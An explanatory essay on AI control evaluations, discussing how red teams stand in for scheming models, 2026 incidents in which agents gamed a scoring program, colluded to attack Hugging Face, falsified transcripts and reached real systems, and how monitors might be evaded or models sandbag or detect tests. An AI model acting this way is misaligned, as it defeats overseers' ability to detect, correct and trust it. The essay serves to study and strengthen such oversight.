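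Experts disagreed about how to interpret this. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks that talk of agents "going rogue" obscures the decisions of the people who gave them the tools and access. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, takes the incidents extremely seriously because similar behaviour has appeared at several companies that have strong financial reasons to prevent it. The disagreement matters more for predicting how often models will misbehave than for testing safeguards, which have to stop the action whatever the agent's reason.

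One model's conduct in an incident may also be a poor guide to how the next model will behave. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*, three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised the signs and continued. Mythos 5 also noticed them, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest stopped, although later than Anthropic would have liked.

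### The attack on Hugging Face

The other major incident of July 2026 involved far more agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them to test their hacking skills, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

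The figure of 700 out of 1,200 covers only agents that had found the shared message board, so it doesn't show that most of OpenAI's agents would join an attack. These agents were usually looking for a way to cheat because their task was impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be attacked in the required way. Most of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and an OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations.

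The agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. They had already found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they wrongly believed the program would check how they got those answers. METR found that they knew the attack was outside their assignment. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers.

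### What a lone stand-in would miss

A person playing one agent might have thought of attacking an outside company, but could hardly have reproduced the way the agents worked together. One agent passed its notes to another with more time left, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

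Sharing can greatly increase agents' chance of getting the information they need for an attack. If a lone agent has a 0.2% chance of finding a necessary piece of information, 1,200 agents that search independently and share their results have about a 91% chance (1 − 0.998¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91). An evaluation that tests one agent at a time would make the attack look almost impossible. Detection is also less useful when agents are willing to sacrifice themselves, because an agent that gets caught may already have told the others what it learned.

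Redwood usually assumes that all copies of a model can follow the same strategy, which covers part of this, but following a shared plan is different from pooling discoveries during the work. A red team that has read about the incident could write an attack policy for a group and test it with many copies, so incidents are a good source of ideas for human red teams. One of the investigators published an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, so even specialists had something to learn from this incident.

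### What a hidden model would do

Observed misbehaviour is only a lower bound on what models will do. The agents at OpenAI wrote out their plans in their reasoning and showed little interest in hiding that reasoning. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and aimed most of their concealment at the scoring program. A scheming model would mainly try to deceive humans. It might pass up a risky attack on an outside company and wait months for a safer opportunity, leaving its developers with no incident to study.

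This attack was relatively open, yet at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined. There was so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its work but could not rule them out.

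Ideally, an investigator would rerun the same model under different conditions to see whether it would have gone further. METR wants independent researchers to have this kind of access after serious incidents. METR did not have that access in this case because OpenAI had deactivated the research model, and the agreed scope excluded the question of whether the agents would have done anything more harmful.

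AISI thinks natural examples of scheming during deployment would probably be the most informative evidence. Since a competent schemer would try not to provide any, AISI also suggests training models in ways that make scheming more likely and easier to catch, for example by giving a model false information that weakens its awareness of its situation. Researchers could then study how a schemer behaves, but AISI warns that a schemer made easy to catch may be too unlike the real threat.

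## Is the red team better at this than the model?

A human red team can show a developer what a scheming model might achieve only if the team is at least as good at defeating safeguards as the model is. Supporters of control evaluations think this was plausibly true of the models they wrote about. Sceptics doubt that anyone could show it, or expect it to stop being true as models improve. This disagreement matters more than most others about the method, because a red team that is worse than the model can make bad safeguards look good, however careful the evaluators are otherwise.

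### What the assumption has to support

Balesni and colleagues say that any strong control argument requires the red team to be more capable than the model at defeating safeguards, but they know of no reliable way to show that it is. They list four advantages that give reason to expect the red team to be more capable, but these don't measure how much more.

The paper's imagined company shows how much depends on this assumption. With the final safeguards, automated monitoring misses 1% of attacks and human reviewers miss 0.5% of the attacks that reach them, so about 1.5% go undetected. Half of those fail through the agent's own mistakes, leaving a success rate of about 0.75%, which the judge accepts. In its written argument, the company then has to claim that the red team's attack policies are as capable as a real misaligned agent, and that the evaluation missed no significantly better strategy.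 "As capable" is a weaker standard than the "more capable" used elsewhere in the paper, and it leaves no margin for error.

With no safeguards, the same agent succeeded about half the time, so an attack that the safeguards failed to detect might also work about half the time. If the company thinks there is a 1.5% chance that the agent would find such an attack, its risk estimate doubles from 0.75% to about 1.5% (0.985 × 0.75% + 0.015 × 50%). The company has no good way to tell whether the chance of finding such an attack is 0.1%, 1.5% or 10%.

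A red team can be better at this task than the model without being more intelligent in general. A model can write code far faster than any person and still choose a foolish plan. In most control evaluations the model carries out the attack itself, so the comparison depends mainly on how much each side knows about the safeguards and how well it plans around them.

### What METR found in early 2026

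METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored its agents. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and how well it would survive attempts to find it and shut it down.

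METR's *Progress Report* (2026) assessed AI agents using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, among other evidence. The agents did best where progress was easy to check, as in rebuilding an existing program or finding software vulnerabilities. They could finish some projects of this kind that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, which are the skills a red team needs most. METR, as quoted by 80,000 Hours, says that agents often made "critical judgment errors that competent humans would have been unlikely to make".

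Feedback is part of the explanation. Agents do much better when they can try something, get a clear signal and try again. An attack on a company's safeguards seldom allows this, because a failed attempt may expose the attacker. This supports the view that people are ahead, but it also suggests that they could lose their lead if an agent found somewhere to practise unobserved and learn from repeated attempts.

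METR also tested planning more directly. Its red-teamer at Anthropic compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around the company's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance when asked to tell them apart. The test measured only whether models could recognise a good plan. 80,000 Hours presumes that they would be even worse at inventing one. This is likely but not certain, because a model might come up with one good attack without being able to judge other people's.

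With only 32 strategies, a model that got half right could have a true accuracy between about 32% and 68%, if each strategy counts as an independent question. That range rules out anything close to expert judgement but not a modest amount of skill. The person who compiled the set had also spent weeks studying Anthropic's systems, so a model with sound judgement might have failed because it didn't know how those systems worked. The model should be compared with an expert who is new to the company.

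METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents couldn't have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. This gives some support to using human red teams, because an expert who can plan a bigger and longer-lasting attack than the model could is a cautious stand-in for it.

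The pilot's terms limit how far readers can rely on the conclusion. Companies could redact information about themselves, or withdraw silently before approving any of it for publication. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

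Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers newer models, including Mythos 5, and still claims that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first two limitations it lists are that those capabilities might be stronger than the company believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked from the document alone rather than measuring the models' capabilities again.

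### A person in the place of a hostile model

The red-teamer, METR's David Rein, spent three weeks inside Anthropic at the suggestion of a member of its staff. He had access to the company's internal systems. His task was to imagine he was an evil version of Claude, Anthropic's model, and work out how to start a rogue deployment without getting caught.

He succeeded against the existing monitors with modest effort. According to 80,000 Hours, he concluded that models could exploit many weaknesses relatively easily "if they have the right facts/knowledge". He suspected the system contained at least 5 to 20 basic vulnerabilities of this sort, many of them easy to guess but many others far from obvious. He also thought a misaligned model would need to take so many actions to achieve anything important that Anthropic would catch it within days or at most weeks. The company could then undo most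 of the small early steps.

Rein could also think in private. METR reports that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had read his notes and brainstorming. By contrast, METR found that the most capable model at each company could not carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down, and the company can monitor what it writes. METR therefore judged that defeating the monitors would be very hard for the models of that time, even though a person had done it without much trouble.

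Rein's success showed that the weaknesses existed and that an informed expert could exploit them. Much of his advantage over a model may have come from having more information. Suppose a model has exactly his skill, and the attack depends on four internal facts. Anyone who knows all four succeeds 60% of the time. Rein has looked them up, but the model has to guess, with a 30% chance of being right about each. Its chance of success is 0.6 × 0.3⁴, or about 0.5%. If it then finds a document containing three of the facts, its chance rises to 18% without any improvement in its planning.

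The exercise at OpenAI in July and August 2026 gave its two researchers similar help. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. One vulnerability they found could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. Some of the company's agents may work with the same code and documents every day, but they could hardly ask an engineer about the monitoring system without attracting attention.

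### Knowledge or judgement

A model may fall short because it lacks facts or because it plans badly, and the difference matters a good deal. Evaluators could find out which by giving people and models the same planning task, first without the company's internal information and then with it. The success rates in this table are invented.

| Who plans the attack | Without internal information | With internal information |
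| --- | --- | --- |
| An outside expert | 20% | 60% |
| A model that mainly lacks knowledge | 1% | 55% |
| A model that mainly lacks judgement | 1% | 5% |

An evaluation that compares an informed expert with an uninformed model would report 60% against 1% in either case. But if someone carelessly disclosed the missing information in a single document, the model that mainly lacks knowledge might nearly match the expert, while the other would still be far behind.

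The evidence from Anthropic points to both problems. Rein's remark about the right facts suggests that lack of knowledge was a serious obstacle. But he also found one type of weakness that he could easily use and that models handled terribly even with his close guidance, which looks more like poor judgement or execution.

A developer whose models mainly lack knowledge of its safeguards is relying on secrecy, and it may not know how much the models have learned. The agent in Balesni and colleagues' imagined company can read the code repositories and the internal chat, where engineers might well discuss the safeguards. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that models may understand their oversight better than researchers believe. An evaluation with a fully informed red team already allows for this if the red team also plans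 at least as well as the model.

### Where people may be weaker

Speed is the most obvious human weakness. Rein's three weeks come to roughly 120 working hours, which a hundred copies of a model could match in a little over an hour. That would be an enormous advantage if the copies had an expert's judgement, but it hardly helps if they all make the same bad decision.

In a simulation, evaluators can make up for some of the red team's slowness by pausing the simulation, so that the team gets an hour for a decision that a model would make in a second. They can't do this when the attack involves live conversation. In Google DeepMind's hiring test, for example, more planning time would not have made the human saboteurs reply faster.

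Humans' advantage in planning privately depends on how today's models work. If a new design let models reason at length internally, they could plan privately too, and the red team might lose a lead that seemed comfortable by the next evaluation.

A model has also read more widely than any specialist. Someone who knows monitoring software well may know nothing about how a partner company processes invoices, and so might miss which corrupted entries would do the most damage. A larger red team with more kinds of experts can fill some of these gaps. Search engines and trusted models also help, but people still have to know what to ask.

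The red team's weakness at drawing conclusions from small cues may be the hardest to correct. Language models have long been better than people at predicting text, and learning to do so seems to have taught them to infer a surprising amount about the source of a short passage. Some researchers call this ability "truesight". A model might use it to work out who wrote an instruction or whether its task is real.

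### Using people to find out whether a model could spot a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Developers can't fully measure it before deployment, because they would have to deploy the model to see whether it noticed the difference, and they don't want to do that until they know it isn't scheming.

Some researchers have proposed putting people in the model's place here too. A trusted red team, with help from AI, would work in two kinds of environment, one that imitates the developer's tests and one that carries the dangers of a real deployment. In the second, the team could run code, submit jobs to a computing cluster and explore the internet. The team would look for anything that gave the test away, such as a tool that returned unrealistic results. If they couldn't tell the two environments apart, that would be some evidence that a model of roughly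 expert ability couldn't either. The researchers don't claim that this method would work for models far beyond human ability.

The proposers split the task into exploring the environment for clues and drawing conclusions from them. They think people will remain competitive at exploration. People can also explore a real system safely, whereas letting an untrusted model do so would be dangerous, and the model might not make a genuine effort. They accept that people are worse at drawing conclusions, so they would use the model's own ability for that part. The developer would label each record of the team's exploration as test or real, then train part of the model to predict the label. The model takes no actions during this training, and the proposers think it unlikely that an expert-level model could resist it. They expect the resulting classifier to draw conclusions from the records at least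 as well as the model would.

People also have clues that the model lacks. They can notice how long a reply takes, and they may know that the company stopped using a piece of software yesterday, which the model couldn't have learned from training data that ended months ago. These clues make the test more conservative. A judge could ask the team to disregard them, but people can't easily forget what they have noticed, and a trained classifier would use any difference it found.

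The proposers identify one main gap in their design, which uses the model's ability to draw inferences only after people have finished exploring. A real model could use an early hunch to decide where to look next, and so might find clues that the red team missed. The proposers had no strong evidence about whether models can do this.

The full exercise would be expensive, particularly if it needed specialists, so the proposers suggest cheaper checks first. In the simplest, a classifier sees only the opening prompt. Balesni and colleagues describe a similar existing test, in which a model sees 400 examples, half from AI benchmarks and half from real conversations with users. To pass, it must mistake fewer than 5% of the benchmark examples for real use. A poor score on the prompt alone is weak evidence about how a model would do if it could explore. A more informative check uses records from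 a weaker model the company has already released, but that model is probably not trying very hard to work out whether it is in a test or in real use.

Even if a red team did no better than chance at telling real jobs from fake ones, a schemer could still be a serious risk, because it needs to recognise only one good opportunity with confidence. Suppose one real job in a million is too complicated for anyone to have faked. A sample of 10,000 real jobs would have only about a 1% chance of including such a job, but a deployment of a billion would contain about a thousand of them.

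### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would give people and models the same planning tasks, with the same information and time, and repeat the comparison for each new generation of models. The people should include experts who had no part in writing the tasks. The evaluators would also have to check any success by hand, because METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching steps to complete them or appear to have completed them.

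This experiment needs the model's honest effort, and evaluators use people in the first place because they can't count on that. Training the model on good examples helps, but only if the examples suit it. Balesni and colleagues illustrate this with physics problems. If every training example uses algebra, a model that was better at running simulations will drift away from its best method. Similarly, a model trained on plans written by people might learn to plan like a person and stop showing a more dangerous ability, without any intention to deceive.

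Balesni and colleagues also suggest testing models at regular steps of general ability and tracking the trend. If planning scores rise steadily for several generations, then level off or fall while everything else improves, evaluators should suspect that the latest model is deliberately underperforming. This works only if planning ability normally grows smoothly, and Anthropic lists a sudden change among the things that could prove its assessment wrong.

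Some of the tasks could come from real weaknesses that people have already found. OpenAI's evaluators assessed its monitoring system as of 21 July or earlier, and CNA reports that they gave the company a 61-page account of their findings. If OpenAI kept a copy of the old system, it could test how many of those weaknesses a model finds. This could show that a model matches people at finding weaknesses, but not that it is better than them, because nobody has a list of the weaknesses that people missed.

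Planted weaknesses, the positive controls described earlier, can show both. Suppose one group plants 40 of them, and a red team and a model search for them separately.

| | Model finds it | Model misses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People find it** | 15 | 15 |
| **People miss it** | 5 | 5 |

The red team finds 30 and the model finds 20, so the red team is clearly better overall. But the model also finds five that the red team missed, or 12.5% of the total, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 27%. A company that looked only at the totals would wrongly conclude that its red team was a cautious stand-in for the model.

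Repairs make this worse. Once the blue team has fixed the 30 weaknesses that people found, ten remain. If the same people search again, they may find nothing new even though the model can still find five of the ten. Each round removes the weaknesses that people are good at spotting, so the remaining ones are increasingly those on which people and models differ. Comparing the totals, 30 against 20, doesn't measure this difference, so the company needs to count the weaknesses that only the model found.

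If that count had been zero out of 40, the company could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 7% of weaknesses like the planted ones were visible to the model and not to its red team. Even then, the model might have hidden some that it found. A high score is easier to trust than a low one, because a model can't point out a planted weakness that it hasn't found, except by luck or by cheating. These experiments could therefore show quite convincingly that people have fallen behind, but would give much weaker evidence that they are still ahead. A company could decide beforehand that if a model finds even one serious weakness that its red team missed, it will stop treating the red team's best attack as an upper limit on what the model could do.

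## Can the red team be relied on to search and report?

A red team that is better than the model can still give a false sense of safety. It may search half-heartedly, lack access to the systems it should attack, or find a weakness it isn't allowed to disclose outside the company. In each case the public hears of no serious flaw, just as it would if the safeguards were good.

Kaur's formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a red team has a 90% chance of getting through seriously weak safeguards and a 10% chance of getting through acceptable ones. If it always tries its hardest and reports every success, one failed campaign multiplies the odds of a serious weakness by 0.11. Now suppose outsiders hear of only half the successes the team could have had. The chance that they hear of one falls to 45% for seriously weak safeguards and 5% for acceptable ones, so hearing of none lowers the odds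 less, multiplying them by 0.58 (0.55 / 0.95). The result is the same whether the team never looked for the other successes or found them and didn't report them.

### Why a red team might not try its hardest

Finding a flaw in the safeguards can delay a release, which the developer usually doesn't want. Balesni and colleagues point out that a red team with an interest in early deployment therefore has a reason to be less than fully effective. Testers can fall short without being dishonest, and one who stops after a respectable effort looks much like one who has run out of ideas. Balesni and colleagues suggest four remedies but call the problem open.

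One way to encourage the red team to search and report is to tie part of its pay to the flaws it finds, with more for more severe flaws. The difference in reward may have to be large. Suppose a tester can spend three weeks looking for either a minor flaw, with a 90% chance of success, or a severe one, with a 10% chance. The reward for the severe flaw has to be more than nine times as large for looking for it to have the higher expected reward. Someone other than the tester also has to decide how severe each flaw is.

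Paying such bonuses to outside evaluators would conflict with a public letter that more than 100 researchers signed in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter says that an evaluator's pay and other rewards should never depend on what it finds. The main worry is presumably payment for good news, but the wording also rules out payment for bad news. A developer could pay bonuses to its own red team and still meet the letter's condition by having outsiders without such bonuses check the work.

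Another remedy is to use testers who have no stock options or other financial stake in the developer. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. AVERI, which audits AI developers, also refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

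An evaluator with its own money still needs the developer's permission for access, which gives it an incentive to be careful about what it reports. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, stood by their findings. But they said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

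Balesni and colleagues' third suggestion is to bring in government institutes or specialist organisations. This has the same weakness if the developer can choose among them and not invite a harsh one back. A government institute with a legal right of entry would be in a stronger position.

The last remedy is a culture in which people report flaws even when this is bad for their organisation. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has such a culture, although private interviews with staff would help.

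### A blue team that prepares for the expected attack

The blue team has a similar problem. It can do well in the evaluation by preparing for the attacks it expects from this particular red team, without making the safeguards much better against other attacks. Balesni and colleagues list several ways to encourage more general defences, but most of these methods have side effects.

They suggest paying the blue team more if it wins in fewer rounds. This rewards sturdy safeguards but also gives the blue team a reason to call good attacks unfair, which makes the judge's job harder. Company stock could align the blue team with the developer's long-term interests, although an employee who plans to sell next year may care more about the next release. A bonus that depends on incidents over several years comes closer to what the developer wants. But serious incidents may be too rare to distinguish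 good work from luck, and people who are paid more when fewer incidents are found have a reason not to look for them.

Choosing red teamers who are worried about the threat seems less risky. The developer could also limit what the blue team knows about successful attacks, so that it can't just block each one. The blue team needs to see some attacks to make repairs, so the red team might disclose six out of ten successful attacks and keep the other four for the retest. If the new safeguards stop all six and none of the four, the blue team has probably fixed only the examples it saw.

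### The pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, each organisation sent one researcher, and both had supervised access to code and staff, using OpenAI devices that never left the premises. If both worked every weekday, they had 32 working days between them, including time spent learning how the system worked.

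The testers found weaknesses, but they had not verified OpenAI's reported fixes to its production safeguards when they published their summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system during the tests, so the findings describe an earlier version.

The public got only a broad summary of METR and Redwood's 61-page report, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions, as they could in some earlier evaluations, but they said they expected greater transparency in future. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* adds that the pilot was meant to try out what deep access for outsiders could look like, not to give the public a full view of the system.

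The pilot is good evidence that outsiders with this access can find problems a developer has missed. It gives the public much weaker evidence of how safe OpenAI's monitoring is now.

### Anthropic's terms for METR and Accenture

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let "embedded evaluators" work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access because many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the monitors cover every deployment, and a tester who receives only the finished model can't check these. This reason applies directly to control evaluations. Apollo has an interest in the matter, since it has become an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument holds regardless.

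Anthropic first chose the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

The researchers' letter also says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with leading AI companies. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Accenture helps businesses and governments use AI, and Anthropic presents this work as useful experience. The work also gives Accenture a commercial reason to stay on good terms with model developers. A fixed fee would satisfy the letter's rule against payment for particular findings, but an evaluator that hopes for a renewed contract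 may still hesitate to embarrass its client.

METR funds its own work at Anthropic, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

METR has much better terms for publication. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the arrangement announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages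 its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

Anthropic is building three levels of access for evaluators, with METR at the top. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can make redactions, which they can challenge. An outsider therefore needs to know an evaluator's level before giving much weight to a favourable result, because a company that approves reports could hold back the unfavourable ones.

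Anthropic compares the top level to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replies that large banks get teams of inspectors and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of internal documents. Six people could still test one set of safeguards thoroughly, though this would not be an inspection of the whole company.

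METR's first long assessment inside Anthropic shows the limits of a right to publish conclusions when the evidence stays secret. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's report, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, says that METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk but that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, a broader power than the narrow categories it announced in October would allow. METR concluded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. The assessment covered the pace of research rather than safeguards, but the details of a monitoring system are probably at least as sensitive.

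### OpenAI's narrower agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of the assignments are close to control evaluations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will assess whether selected models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it, and that METR will assess monitoring as well as alignment. Goodfire will help OpenAI debug its models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. It will publish what it discovers, but much of this is blue-team work.

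The terms disappointed many researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assignment is smaller than METR proposed in October. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the four can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem able to talk to employees.

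Requiring engineers to speak to the red team through an official process could seriously weaken the team. The engineer who maintains a safeguard knows where it doesn't work as documented, but may decide not to mention this through official channels.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements, which he notes were voluntary, but argues that they fall short of the promised employee-level access. His assessment seems fair, but the announcement had one clear benefit. Because OpenAI named the assessors before they had results, outsiders will notice if one of the four never publishes.

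### The case for keeping some findings secret

Developers have good reasons to limit what evaluators publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. Companies also worry that an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival. One proposal is to bar people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

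Publishing a weakness carries an added risk in control evaluations, because the description could end up in the training data of the models that the safeguards are meant to contain. Even a description of a repaired weakness may reveal how the developer thinks about monitoring.

The information a company most wants to protect is often what outsiders need to judge the risk. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, weeks after both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. If a developer withholds both the method of an attack and the number of attacks that succeeded, the public has to trust it. Developers have a strong case for keeping the method secret, but a weak one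 for withholding the number.

### What a published evaluation should state

A summary can be useful even if it is short and keeps the methods secret. For example, with invented figures, it might say that two people spent 16 days testing the safeguards as they stood on 1 March, with access to the source code but not to the internal chat. They tried 20 attacks, of which 12 failed, five succeeded and three were abandoned for lack of time. The summary leaves out the details of the five successes. The company says it has fixed all five, and the evaluators have retested two.

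A reader can judge how far the search got from the time spent and the three abandoned attacks. To judge the time spent, the reader needs to know when the evaluators received the material as well as how many days they were on site. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had six days over three visits, but they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

The report should also list what the red team was allowed and anything the company refused to provide, since a failed attack means less if the team couldn't speak to the engineers. It should disclose funding and other ties to the developer too, because they affect how hard a reader should expect the team to have searched.

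The report can give each attack's intended harm and result without explaining the method. If all 12 failed attacks were attempts to steal data, they provide little evidence about sabotage. The report should also identify which failed attacks would have worked with the safeguards off.

Readers need to know whether the company removed anything and whether the conclusions depend on it, because otherwise they can't tell a complete report from a heavily cut one. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack includes a sentence, quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, stating that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where explicitly noted. METR's later report on Anthropic goes further by listing in a table the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage case for Claude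 Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted original and assessed whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for the redactions.

Finally, the report should separate the fixes that the evaluators checked from those the company only says it made. A few spot checks aren't enough, because if three out of ten fixes don't work, retesting three at random will miss all the failed ones 29% of the time. Retesting all ten would usually take far less work than finding the weaknesses did, so a developer that has fixed them has little reason to refuse.
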